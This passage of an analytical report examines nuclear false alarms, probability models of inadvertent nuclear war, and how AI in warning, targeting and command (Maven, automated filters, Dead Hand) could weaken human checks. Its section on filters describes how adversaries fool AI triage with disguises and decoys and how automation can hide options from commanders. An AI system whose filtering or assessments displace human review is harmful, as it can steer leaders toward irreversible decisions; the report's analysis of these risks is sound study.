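Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet and Russian incidents are known. His survey describes no false alarm in Russia's warning system after 1995, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The 1983 alarm became public only about ten years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its officers could publish memoirs, so a similar alarm in 2016 might still be secret.

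Outsiders do not know how well Russia's current satellites work. Forden and colleagues reported in 2000 that the earlier satellites could watch American missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day. Podvig believes the newer Tundra satellites can look straight down at the Earth, but Washington Monthly reports that Postol disagrees and that the relevant facts are probably classified.

Russia's written doctrine has also moved away from the Soviet practice of waiting. Since 2020 it has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other means. Podvig thinks that the basic procedures may be unchanged and that the wording may be a deliberate attempt to create uncertainty. If Russia has adopted launch on warning, it has weakened the safeguard that made the 1983 alarm less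 dangerous.

There is no comparable public record of strategic false alarms in China, India or Pakistan. The lack of reports does not show whether these countries have had few false alarms, perhaps because they built fewer warning sensors or did not plan to fire on warning, or whether their governments have kept them secret.

In the best-known recent incident between India and Pakistan, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile and did not retaliate. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and blamed a technical malfunction. In August it dismissed three officers for not following procedure. This was a real launch rather than a false alarm, and Pakistan could publicize it because the missile had landed on its territory. A false alarm in a closed command post would leave nothing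 for outsiders to find.

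## How close the false alarms came to nuclear war

A near miss is an event that did no harm but could have if a few circumstances had been different. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* applies this idea to nuclear weapons. It counts a false alarm as a close call if, for example, word of it reached high-level military or political leaders, or if nuclear forces went on heightened alert because of it. The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 both qualify because bomber crews started their engines.

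This definition is easy to apply but does not measure danger. Under the rules of the time, the engines would have started even if everyone had thought the alarm was false. Lists of close calls also mix events that are dangerous for different reasons, such as a faulty circuit and a coup that disrupts control of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's 2014 list includes the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 along with the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the failed Soviet coup of 1991 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999.

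Experts disagree sharply about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Chatham House concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". Tertrais (2017) argues in *“On the brink”—really?* that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020) dates the last real threat of a thermonuclear war to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in *How Dangerous?*.

### How far each alarm got

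A false alarm can start a nuclear war only if it reaches someone who can order a launch, nothing disproves it in time, and that person gives the order.

| Alarm | Highest level known | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, October 1960 | NORAD | Officers recognised the error |
| Soviet training data, January 1978 | General Staff | Officers cancelled the alarm |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Threat assessment conference | Sensors showed no missiles |
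| Faulty circuit, 3 June 1980 | Threat assessment conference | Sensors showed no missiles |
| Faulty circuit, 6 June 1980 | Missile display conference | NORAD had no confidence in the data |
| Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | General Staff, apparently | Petrov judged it false |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | President Yeltsin, by his own disputed account | The rocket flew away from Russia |

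The 1995 alarm is the only one that may have reached a national leader before it was resolved. No American alarm is known to have led to a missile attack conference, the level that includes the President. Even if Brzezinski did receive his 3 a.m. call, the alarm did not reach Carter, who would have been called next. There is no evidence that any of these alarms was still convincing when a launch decision was due, or that anyone ordered a launch.

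War could also start if one country prepared its forces because of a false alarm and the other detected those preparations and responded to them. Checking its sensors would not help the second country, because the preparations they detected would be real. Reporters asked the Pentagon about such a "chain reaction" after the 1980 alarms, according to the National Security Archive. An unnamed official could not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do".

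### The case for the safeguards

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but people had assessed it correctly, and only people could order a response. Brown wrote in his Department of Defense memorandum that the same boards displayed the computer's output and any sensor indications, so the officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. Brown later assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action.

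The officers in June used a check that NORAD's designers had given them, which did not pass through the faulty equipment, so they did not need luck or unusual courage. They followed their procedures, unlike many of the individuals Chatham House credits with preventing war, "often in disobedience of protocol". If one of the officers had made a mistake, NORAD's commander, other senior officers and the President would still have had to believe the alarm while the sensors continued to show nothing.

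The June alarms are also a limited test of whether officers could stay calm when relations were bad. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. Relations were much worse by June, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, but officers still dismissed the alarms within minutes.

Brown's claim of "no chance" goes further than the evidence. The same check had worked a few times, mostly against false data that looked random, and nobody had tested it in a confrontation as serious as the Cuban missile crisis. Hart and Goldwater were more cautious. They expected more false alerts and wrote that the country would have to rely on its operators to recognise them.

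### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan considered the alarms of 1979 and 1980 "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems because their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one failure spreads quickly to others. Safety devices can make such accidents more likely by adding parts. NORAD sent filler messages to check its lines and ran simulated attacks to test its computers, and both precautions led to false warnings.

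According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that the same alarms could have led officers to launch the bombers "or worse" if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if political tensions had been more serious. Officers held 69 display conferences on possible threats in the first half of 1980, which allows a rough estimate of how likely such a coincidence was. If these conferences occurred at random, the chance that one began during any given half-hour false alarm was about 0.8%. With two or three equipment faults a year, as NORAD estimated, each causing a half-hour alarm, this would happen about once in 50 years.

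Most such coincidences would do little harm, because the real detection would also have to resemble the false attack on the screen. But missile tests and exercises can cluster during a crisis, which would make a coincidence more likely just when officers were most ready to believe an alarm.

Sagan also argued that military organisations learn poorly from their errors. In his view, officials blamed a cheap circuit or a person who had loaded the wrong tape, and overlooked problems in the command system's design. Hart and Goldwater found some evidence of such problems. Four Air Force commands shared management of missile warning, and the Air Force bought its warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers. The system that failed in 1980 had been conceived in 1968 but entered service only in 1979. The senators found no evidence that the divided management had caused the June alarms,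 but thought it would do harm in the long run.

NORAD's record of learning from its false alarms is mixed. It seems to have been better at correcting known faults than at anticipating new ones. False data returned within months of the November 1979 alarm and within three days of the one on 3 June, despite new precautions each time. But NORAD launched interceptors only in November, not in June, and its later changes addressed both faults.

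Normal accident theory explains why false alarms keep occurring better than it predicts how they will end. A false alarm leads to nuclear war only if people decide to launch, whereas an accident in a chemical plant can run its course without any such decision. The theory holds that an accident is inevitable but gives no date, so decades without one cannot refute it. Sagan's more specific claim, that a crisis would weaken the checks, is easier to assess.

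### How a crisis could weaken the checks

According to Bruce Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to three sources when assessing a possible attack: infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning advance signs that an enemy might be preparing to attack. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment (quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*). In a crisis, intelligence could supply one indication, and a single false alarm from a satellite or radar would then be enough to justify high confidence.

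An alarm is more credible during a crisis, but NORAD's rule gave a crisis as much weight as a second sensor. With the hypothetical detector from the earlier calculations, about 9% of single alarms in a crisis would be false, compared with 0.1% of double alarms in peacetime, yet NORAD could have had "high confidence" in either.

Blair added that NORAD worried about saboteurs and jamming, so in a crisis it would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. A radar breakdown could therefore help to confirm an attack even though the radar had detected nothing.

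These rules would have made some false alarms more dangerous than others. The June 1980 alarms might not have gone much further, because no sensor had reported a missile. In October 1979, however, the Mount Hebo radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile, and in a crisis that report could have counted as the second indication. A high-confidence assessment would have brought the President into a missile attack conference but would not have triggered a launch. The President might have doubted that the Soviet Union would start a war with one missile.

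### Blair on launch under attack

Blair also argued that launch under attack weakened the safeguard of waiting for proof. A country that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating will learn that an alarm was false when no warheads land.

Defenders of launch on warning usually argue that a president who has the option does not have to use it. David Wright replied in a 2015 piece for the Union of Concerned Scientists that the option was not worth even a small risk of a mistaken launch. He calculated that if a Russian attack destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. He thought it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050.

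Officials also objected because they wanted the President to keep every option and feared that, if both countries took missiles off alert, each might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright answered that a country with no plan to launch on warning would have no reason to rush. His argument is strong if the submarines and the links that carry orders to them would survive an attack, but American planners were less confident that their command posts would survive.

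The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not come close to causing a launch, although Blair identified a real weakness in launch under attack. Officers rejected each alarm within minutes, but the one on 3 June 1980 did not formally end for about half an hour, roughly the flight time of an ICBM. An alarm that was harder to disprove could have used up the time available for a decision.

Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, a check that launch under attack removes. Podvig notes that the threshold for the Soviet preliminary command was "not prohibitively high", because this command did not order a launch. Soviet leaders could therefore have believed a false alarm, issued the preliminary command and still discovered the mistake before launching.

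### What a record without disaster can prove

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, but it does not follow that the probability is zero. If there have been *n* independent alarms without a launch, and each had the same probability of leading to one, the 95% upper bound on that probability is:

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980, the upper bound on the chance of a conference ending in a launch is about 53%. At that probability, all four would end safely only 5% of the time. The bound is the highest probability that this test does not reject, not an estimate of the risk, and a probability of zero fits the record better.

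| Events counted | Number | Upper bound per event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that may have reached a national leader | 1 | 95% |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 147 | 2% |
| All display conferences | 3,850 | 0.08% |

*95% upper bounds on the chance of a launch, given that none occurred*

How close the false alarms appear to have come to nuclear war depends on which events are counted. Few people would think the routine display conferences could have led to war, so counting them as narrow escapes makes the system look safer than it was. Counting only the four threat assessment conferences makes it look too dangerous, because that ignores how often officers resolved possible threats at a lower level.

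Counting more events also reveals little about the risk per year. Four conferences with a 53% chance of launch each would lead to about two launches in 18 months on average, and 147 with a 2% chance each would lead to about three. Nobody believes the risk was that high, but ruling it out by statistics alone would take a record of more than 18 months without a launch.

The formula also assumes that the alarms were independent and equally dangerous. The June 1980 alarms had the same cause, and many of the same procedures were in use throughout the period. More importantly, nearly all the counted events occurred outside a major crisis. If Blair was right about NORAD's rules, a hundred safe alarms in peacetime are little evidence of how dangerous the next one would be in a crisis.

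Bennett points out that governments have strong incentives to hide close calls, and the missing cases could raise or lower estimates of the danger. If many more false alarms ended safely at an early stage, each one was less dangerous than the known record suggests, though they happened more often. But a secret alarm that reached a president or general secretary would be worrying, because there is almost no evidence of what leaders do at that point.

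A selection effect also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) note in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that a large enough nuclear war might leave nobody to study the record. People who can count past nuclear wars will therefore tend to find that no such war has occurred. A clean record is still some evidence, because many people would survive a smaller nuclear war and would know that it had happened.

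### A model of inadvertent nuclear war

To estimate an annual risk, Barrett and colleagues modelled the steps between a false alarm and a launch. They studied inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one country wrongly believes it is under attack and fires what it thinks is a counterattack. Baum and colleagues summarise the core of the model as a product:

**Launches per year = false alarms per year × P(threat assessment conference) × P(missile attack conference) × P(launch order)**

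Each probability assumes that the alarm has already passed the previous step. The full model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a failure. It has separate branches for calm periods and crises. It also separates ordinary false alarms from terrorist nuclear attacks that a government mistakes for an attack by the other country. Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain input a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values.

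| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Average time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
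| Launch if an alarm reaches leaders in a calm period | 0% to 100%, average 33% | One case, the 1995 rocket |
| Launch if an alarm reaches leaders in a crisis | 0% to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

*Main inputs to the model; the two averages follow from its formulas*

In the model, a display conference that remains unresolved during a crisis can also bring leaders into the decision. The chance that a conference is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−w/y), where *y* is the average time to resolve one. If *y* is 3.5 minutes and leaders have 20 minutes to decide, about 0.3% of conferences are unresolved at the deadline. If an apparent submarine attack leaves leaders 3.25 minutes, about 40% are.

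Barrett and colleagues estimated an average 2% chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Terrorist attacks contributed little to the risk. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in a calm period, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. About half of the estimated average risk therefore depends on whether a leader would believe an alarm outside a crisis.

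### How far to trust the model

The launch probabilities are the weakest inputs. For crises, Barrett and colleagues had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For calm periods, they started from the same assumption and updated it with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which they counted as one alarm that reached a leader without causing a launch. This lowered the average probability from 50% to 33%.

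If Podvig's doubts about the nuclear suitcase are right and the alarm never reached Yeltsin for a decision, the model has no cases for calm periods either, and the average goes back up to 50%. It would rise even though one of the most frightening stories about false alarms had turned out to be less serious, because the method treats a lack of data as a substantial chance of launch.

Barrett and colleagues noticed that a fall in false alarms reduces the model's estimate of risk by less than one would expect. Fewer threat assessment conferences mean fewer cases in which an alarm stopped at that level, so the model assigns a higher probability that the next alarm will reach leaders.

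The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures are similar to American ones, and that each country is equally likely to receive a false warning. Podvig's account of the Soviet procedure contradicts this. If he is right, a false alarm alone could not have caused a Soviet launch, and the model overstates that part of the risk. Russia may have changed the procedure since, however.

Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. The American alarm counts were 30 years old when the paper appeared, because NORAD had stopped releasing them in the 1980s. Barrett and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism, but that the model left out many ways the system could fail. They advised readers to rely more on ranges and overall trends than on specific figures.

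The historical record is a weak test of the model. Barrett and colleagues assumed that similar warning systems had been in use for 37 years, from 1975 to 2012. With no inadvertent war in that time, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is about 8%, well above their average estimate. A true risk of 2% a year would give a 47% chance of 37 years without a war, and a risk of 0.02% would give a chance of more than 99%. The absence of war therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

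The engineer Martin Hellman estimated in 2008 that nuclear deterrence between the two countries fails at a rate of about 1% a year from all causes. This is similar to the model's median, but the two estimates are not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rates from Hellman. Hellman also included deliberate escalation, which the model leaves out.

Hellman estimated the yearly risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to full-scale nuclear war. As Baum and colleagues describe it, he used history to estimate 0.06 initiating events a year and a one-in-three chance that each would become a crisis. He then guessed the chances of two steps that have never happened, giving a crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and such use a 10% to 50% chance of becoming a full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a risk between 0.02% and 0.5% a year,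 and the whole 25-fold spread comes from the two guesses.

Later work has not narrowed these ranges. RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* found that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are based largely on intuition and range "from zero to certainty".

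In 2018, Baum and colleagues built a broader model with 14 ways a nuclear war could start, and compiled 60 historical incidents to go with it. They declined to calculate a probability because they thought it would require too much guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. To use the incidents as data, they would first have needed to judge how close each one came to nuclear war, and Chatham House and Tertrais disagree about that.

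## What AI changes in warning and command decisions

Officers ended the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing a processed display with readings directly from the sensors. AI could help officers make that comparison, but it could also leave them with only the processed display. Armed forces already use AI widely to choose targets in conventional war, but there is much less public evidence of its use in nuclear warning.

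### Maven and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets and planning strikes. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) traces it to a 2017 experiment in searching drone footage. Palantir supplies the software, which now combines satellite images, other sensor data and reports on enemy and friendly forces, and offers commanders options for striking a target.

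The United States used Maven from the first day of its war with Iran, 28 February 2026. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report based on unnamed sources. According to that report, Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated hundreds of possible targets with coordinates before the strikes and ranked them by importance. The system also analysed the results of the strikes.

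Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Four minutes is not the time anyone spent on each target, because several teams can review targets at once and planners had prepared many of them before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), called the time available for review "exceedingly small". The number of reviewers may also have fallen. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000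 support staff in 2003.

These figures measure speed and volume, not accuracy. In April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how well Maven had performed in the war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that AI reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, but that alone does not prove AI caused the rise.

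The most serious known error of the Iran campaign came on its first day, when a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether AI contributed to the error or whether human analysts with the same intelligence would have made the same error.

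### Official plans for nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system through which a president learns of an attack, consults advisers and sends orders to nuclear forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a 2025 statement to Congress by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command. Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for critical actions and saw opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data).

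In the defence act for 2025, Congress added its own policy statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists are the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision. The list does not include warning, although a false warning could lead a president to give a valid order.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke in August 2026 about modernising NC3 and integrating AI, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He listed these among several parallel efforts, but that does not establish that AI is already part of the warning system. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Their nuclear example is cybersecurity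 for NC3, a very different task from deciding whether an attack is real.

The risks depend on which task the software performs.

| Task | What AI could do | Main danger | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell a missile from other objects | Missing an unfamiliar attack | Software in development for the US Space Force in 2024 |
| Data fusion | Combine satellites, radars and intelligence | One error affects the whole picture | Pentagon plans announced |
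| Recommendation | Rank threats and propose responses | Wrong advice, or missing options | Maven, in conventional war |
| Launch authority | Order a launch or pass on the power to do so | A false alarm leads to a launch without the leader's decision | A partly automated Soviet system |

The usual case for AI in nuclear warning rests on three claims. AI sorts sensor data better, so there will be fewer false alarms. It works faster, so leaders will have more time. And a human still makes the final decision, so someone will catch the remaining errors.

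### Would better sorting reduce false alarms?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways AI could help. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare an infrared reading with those of earlier launches, or look for patterns that suggest a broken sensor.

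Such software might have recognised the random 2s in NORAD's messages in June 1980 as a fault, although the simpler error checks that NORAD later added could also have caught many such faults. The alarm of November 1979 would have been harder to identify as false. No country has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to use mostly simulations to train software to recognise one. The false data in 1979 came from a simulated attack, so the software might well have classified it as real.

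Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that machine-learning models tend to fail when conditions differ from their training data. For example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston might not work in Germany. The researchers are less worried about predictions based on well-understood physics and directly relevant data, such as where a ballistic missile will land.

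AI is easier to justify for detecting a missile than for deciding whether a war has begun. Warning sensors have recorded many test launches, so engineers have data on how a missile looks and flies. But whether a launch is an attack also depends on political and military circumstances, which Agahi notes an AI system may not understand.

An AI filter can also make a warning system look more reliable while causing it to miss more attacks. Suppose engineers add a filter to the hypothetical detector from the earlier calculations, which gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. If the filter removes 90% of the false alarms and keeps every true one, the share of peacetime alarms that are true rises from 9% to about 50%. If it also removes 1% of the true alarms, the share stays at about 50%, but the system misses 11 attacks in 1,000 instead of 1.

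Operators would see the same fall in false alarms whether or not the filter also removed true ones. To be 95% confident that it removed fewer than 1% of true alarms, engineers would have to test it on about 300 real attacks without an error. They could run 300 simulations instead, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulations.

An enemy could also study what the filter ignores. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which AI monitored hotel cameras. When a person in a simple disguise left by a side exit with their head lowered, the software gave that camera's feed a lower priority. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's walk. Talbert also cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces, though he acknowledges the details are limited.

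People and simpler software can be deceived too, but engineers may not know which features a trained model depends on, so they may find its weaknesses only after an enemy has used them. The false-alarm rate from peacetime testing would not reveal this problem, because sunlight and falling rocket bodies do not change in response to the filter, as an enemy's tactics can.

### One model for every sensor

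Data fusion could help officers notice that a radar track has no matching satellite detection. It could also weaken the two-sensor rule of dual phenomenology. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, an error in that model can make both sensors appear to have detected missiles. Even a small share of common errors greatly reduces the value of a second sensor, as the earlier calculations showed.

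Separate models for each sensor would help, but they would not be fully independent if the same company had trained them on the same simulations. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is combining many of its conventional tools. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. That may save money and work, but with fewer separate systems, people have fewer chances to notice when two disagree.

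The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which try to stop enemy missiles before they leave the ground. It reports that an AI product from the company Rhombus made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78%, were accurate. That rate is little evidence of how well the product would warn of a nuclear attack, because a program that predicted "no nuclear attack" every day would have been right every time so far.

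Such a prediction could still influence how officers interpret a later alarm. If a rule like the one Bruce Blair described at NORAD counted it as strategic intelligence, a wrong forecast and one false radar track would together justify high confidence in an attack. Rhombus officials argue that their software can also calm a crisis. They say that during a confrontation between India and Pakistan, it identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

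### Would leaders have more time?

AI appears to save a lot of time in conventional targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven gave commanders in the Iran war information within minutes that had previously taken hours or days to obtain.

AI can save less time in nuclear warning, since officers took less than six minutes to reject the false attack warning of November 1979. Better software might shorten the discussion, but radar still cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

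Suppose AI saves two minutes, so a president has ten minutes to decide instead of eight. The extra time helps only if the president and advisers use it to check the warning. They could instead consider more elaborate attack options, or planners could set an earlier deadline for the decision to give the missile crews more time.

In the Iran war, American commanders seem to have used the speed of AI mainly to strike more targets. O'Connor reports that early in the war, Admiral Brad Cooper praised AI for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

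This is limited evidence about a nuclear warning. A president who believes missiles are on the way gains little by ordering a response after three minutes instead of eight, as long as American missiles can still leave in time. A leader who hopes to destroy an enemy's missiles before they are launched has more reason to act quickly, so an early prediction could create pressure to act before anyone has had time to disprove it.

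Speed can also create more work for people. Isabelle Williams warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that AI could shorten the time for decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up.

### Can a person catch the remaining errors?

A human decision is a useful safeguard only if the person has other evidence and enough time to examine it. In June 1980, officers doubted the missile warning because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not look like a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. An AI system that sent every post the same plausible assessment would remove the last two clues. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures.

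Officers who saw only "96% chance of attack" on their screens would not be able to tell whether the satellite and radar agreed or whether one strong reading had produced the whole figure. They might not know what the percentage measured, as with the 99.9% that the Thule radar reported in 1960.

Petrov knew his software well enough to doubt it, but officers using a large machine-learning model may not know it nearly as well. Williams adds that the people who build the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

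Users could learn from experience where a system tends to fail, but developers may then change it. In April 2026, Newsmax reported that the Pentagon was considering several companies' models to replace Claude in Maven. An operator's knowledge of one model's mistakes might not apply to its successor.

Language models also make it harder to define what a system has been tested for. Probasco and colleagues object to demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands. They worry that users will treat such a system like a human companion and ask it to do things that nobody has tested.

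The students and cadets in the earlier experiments often caught the machine's errors, but a president with a few minutes and one combined assessment would have far less chance to do so.

### The triage trap

Talbert uses the term "triage trap" for cases in which software removes options before a commander sees them. In automation bias, as he describes it, a commander can see several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander sees only that target and decides whether to approve it.

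Ranking a dangerous object too low and leaving it off the display are problems that need different remedies. Suppose software ranks 1,000 objects and displays the top ten. A careful officer may still find the most dangerous object if it is ranked tenth, but won't see it if it is ranked eleventh, however carefully they examine the display. Training officers to be more sceptical would help in the first case, but in the second the system would have to show more objects or give officers an easy way to search the rest.

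A filter in a nuclear warning system could discard a real missile track before a duty officer saw it. A planning program could list several ways to retaliate but omit the option of waiting for more evidence. The President would still make the final choice, but only among immediate responses.

Talbert's distinction is less clear when the missing evidence is still available elsewhere. In the hotel exercise, the software had ranked the footage low but not deleted it, so the analyst could recover it. An officer who could open the hidden data but instead relies on the lack of an alert makes an ordinary error of omission. The triage trap is a separate problem mainly when people do not know that something is missing or cannot retrieve it in time.

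Filtering also began long before AI. The American warning computers of 1980 processed most radar data before other command posts received it, and the "Decision Handbook" limited the options presented to a president. Without some filtering, a commander would have too much information to use. Talbert accepts this, and blames the software less than the institutions that reward speed. He wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty.

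Little evidence shows how often the trap occurs. Talbert mentions reports that Israeli officers spent very little time reviewing targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender, though he calls the reports politically contested. Kahn and colleagues write that early claims of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' rules may explain how officers used Lavender better than its display does.

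### The case for limited use

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning usually want to leave launch decisions to humans. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, calls a ban on all AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He thinks AI will greatly improve detection and early warning, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the President.

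This position answers some of the objections. A program that detects missiles from their speed and path can learn from real test launches, even though nobody has data from a nuclear war. A program that looks for faulty sensors does not need to judge an enemy's intentions. Officers can also keep the direct sensor displays and use AI as an extra check.

People may also struggle without AI. Agahi points out that analysts may be unable to process growing amounts of satellite and radar data fast enough in a crisis. Using an imperfect filter could be safer than leaving a tired officer to handle hundreds of tracks alone, especially if the officer can see what the filter has removed.

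McGuire's argument is weakest where it separates warning from decision. A president who sees a convincing but false assessment may order a launch, so AI can cause the mistake even if it is kept away from the final order. Limited use is easiest to defend when the AI adds evidence that officers can check, and much harder when it replaces their other displays or combines everything into one judgement.

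### Giving a machine authority to launch

A country could also automate part of the launch decision on purpose. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system was meant to monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking official.

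Even Dead Hand had a human in the loop, but that person would have been a weak safeguard against a false detection. They might have had no contact with superiors and little evidence beyond what the system supplied.

Some American writers have argued that the United States needs a similar system to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a country might use automation to make threats. They gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A government might therefore accept a greater risk of accidental war because that risk makes its threats more effective, and better sensors would not remove this incentive.

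### The 2024 statement by the United States and China

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, and he still considered that a success. McGuire said that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

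The 2024 statement was narrower than the American policy of 2022, under which a human would remain in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. "Informing" can include warning and advice, whereas the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Under its terms, AI could detect an apparent attack, combine the evidence, judge the attack real and recommend a response, as long as a human gave the order.

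The statement also sets no minimum time for human review, does not require leaders to see the original sensor data, and gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing. Vaddi noted that governments keep their military uses of AI secret, which would make checking difficult. Britain and France have made commitments similar to the American one of 2022, but the 2024 statement does not apply to Russia or any other nuclear-armed country.

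The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The statement still has some value without them, because it rules out an openly automated launch decision and gives diplomats agreed wording from which to negotiate something more specific.

### Three assessments from 2026

Scharre and Depp, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation all want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons, but they disagree on how much AI is already used in nuclear decisions and on how much human control would achieve.

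In June, Scharre and Depp described nuclear AI as a low priority for the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence, other operations and office work. They called the 2024 statement a valuable first step but thought much work remained. Williams, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September, was more alarmed. She wrote that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise and that its role in nuclear operations was "an emerging reality". She considers human control insufficient and wants governments to include AI in fail-safe reviews, which look for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident or without authorisation.

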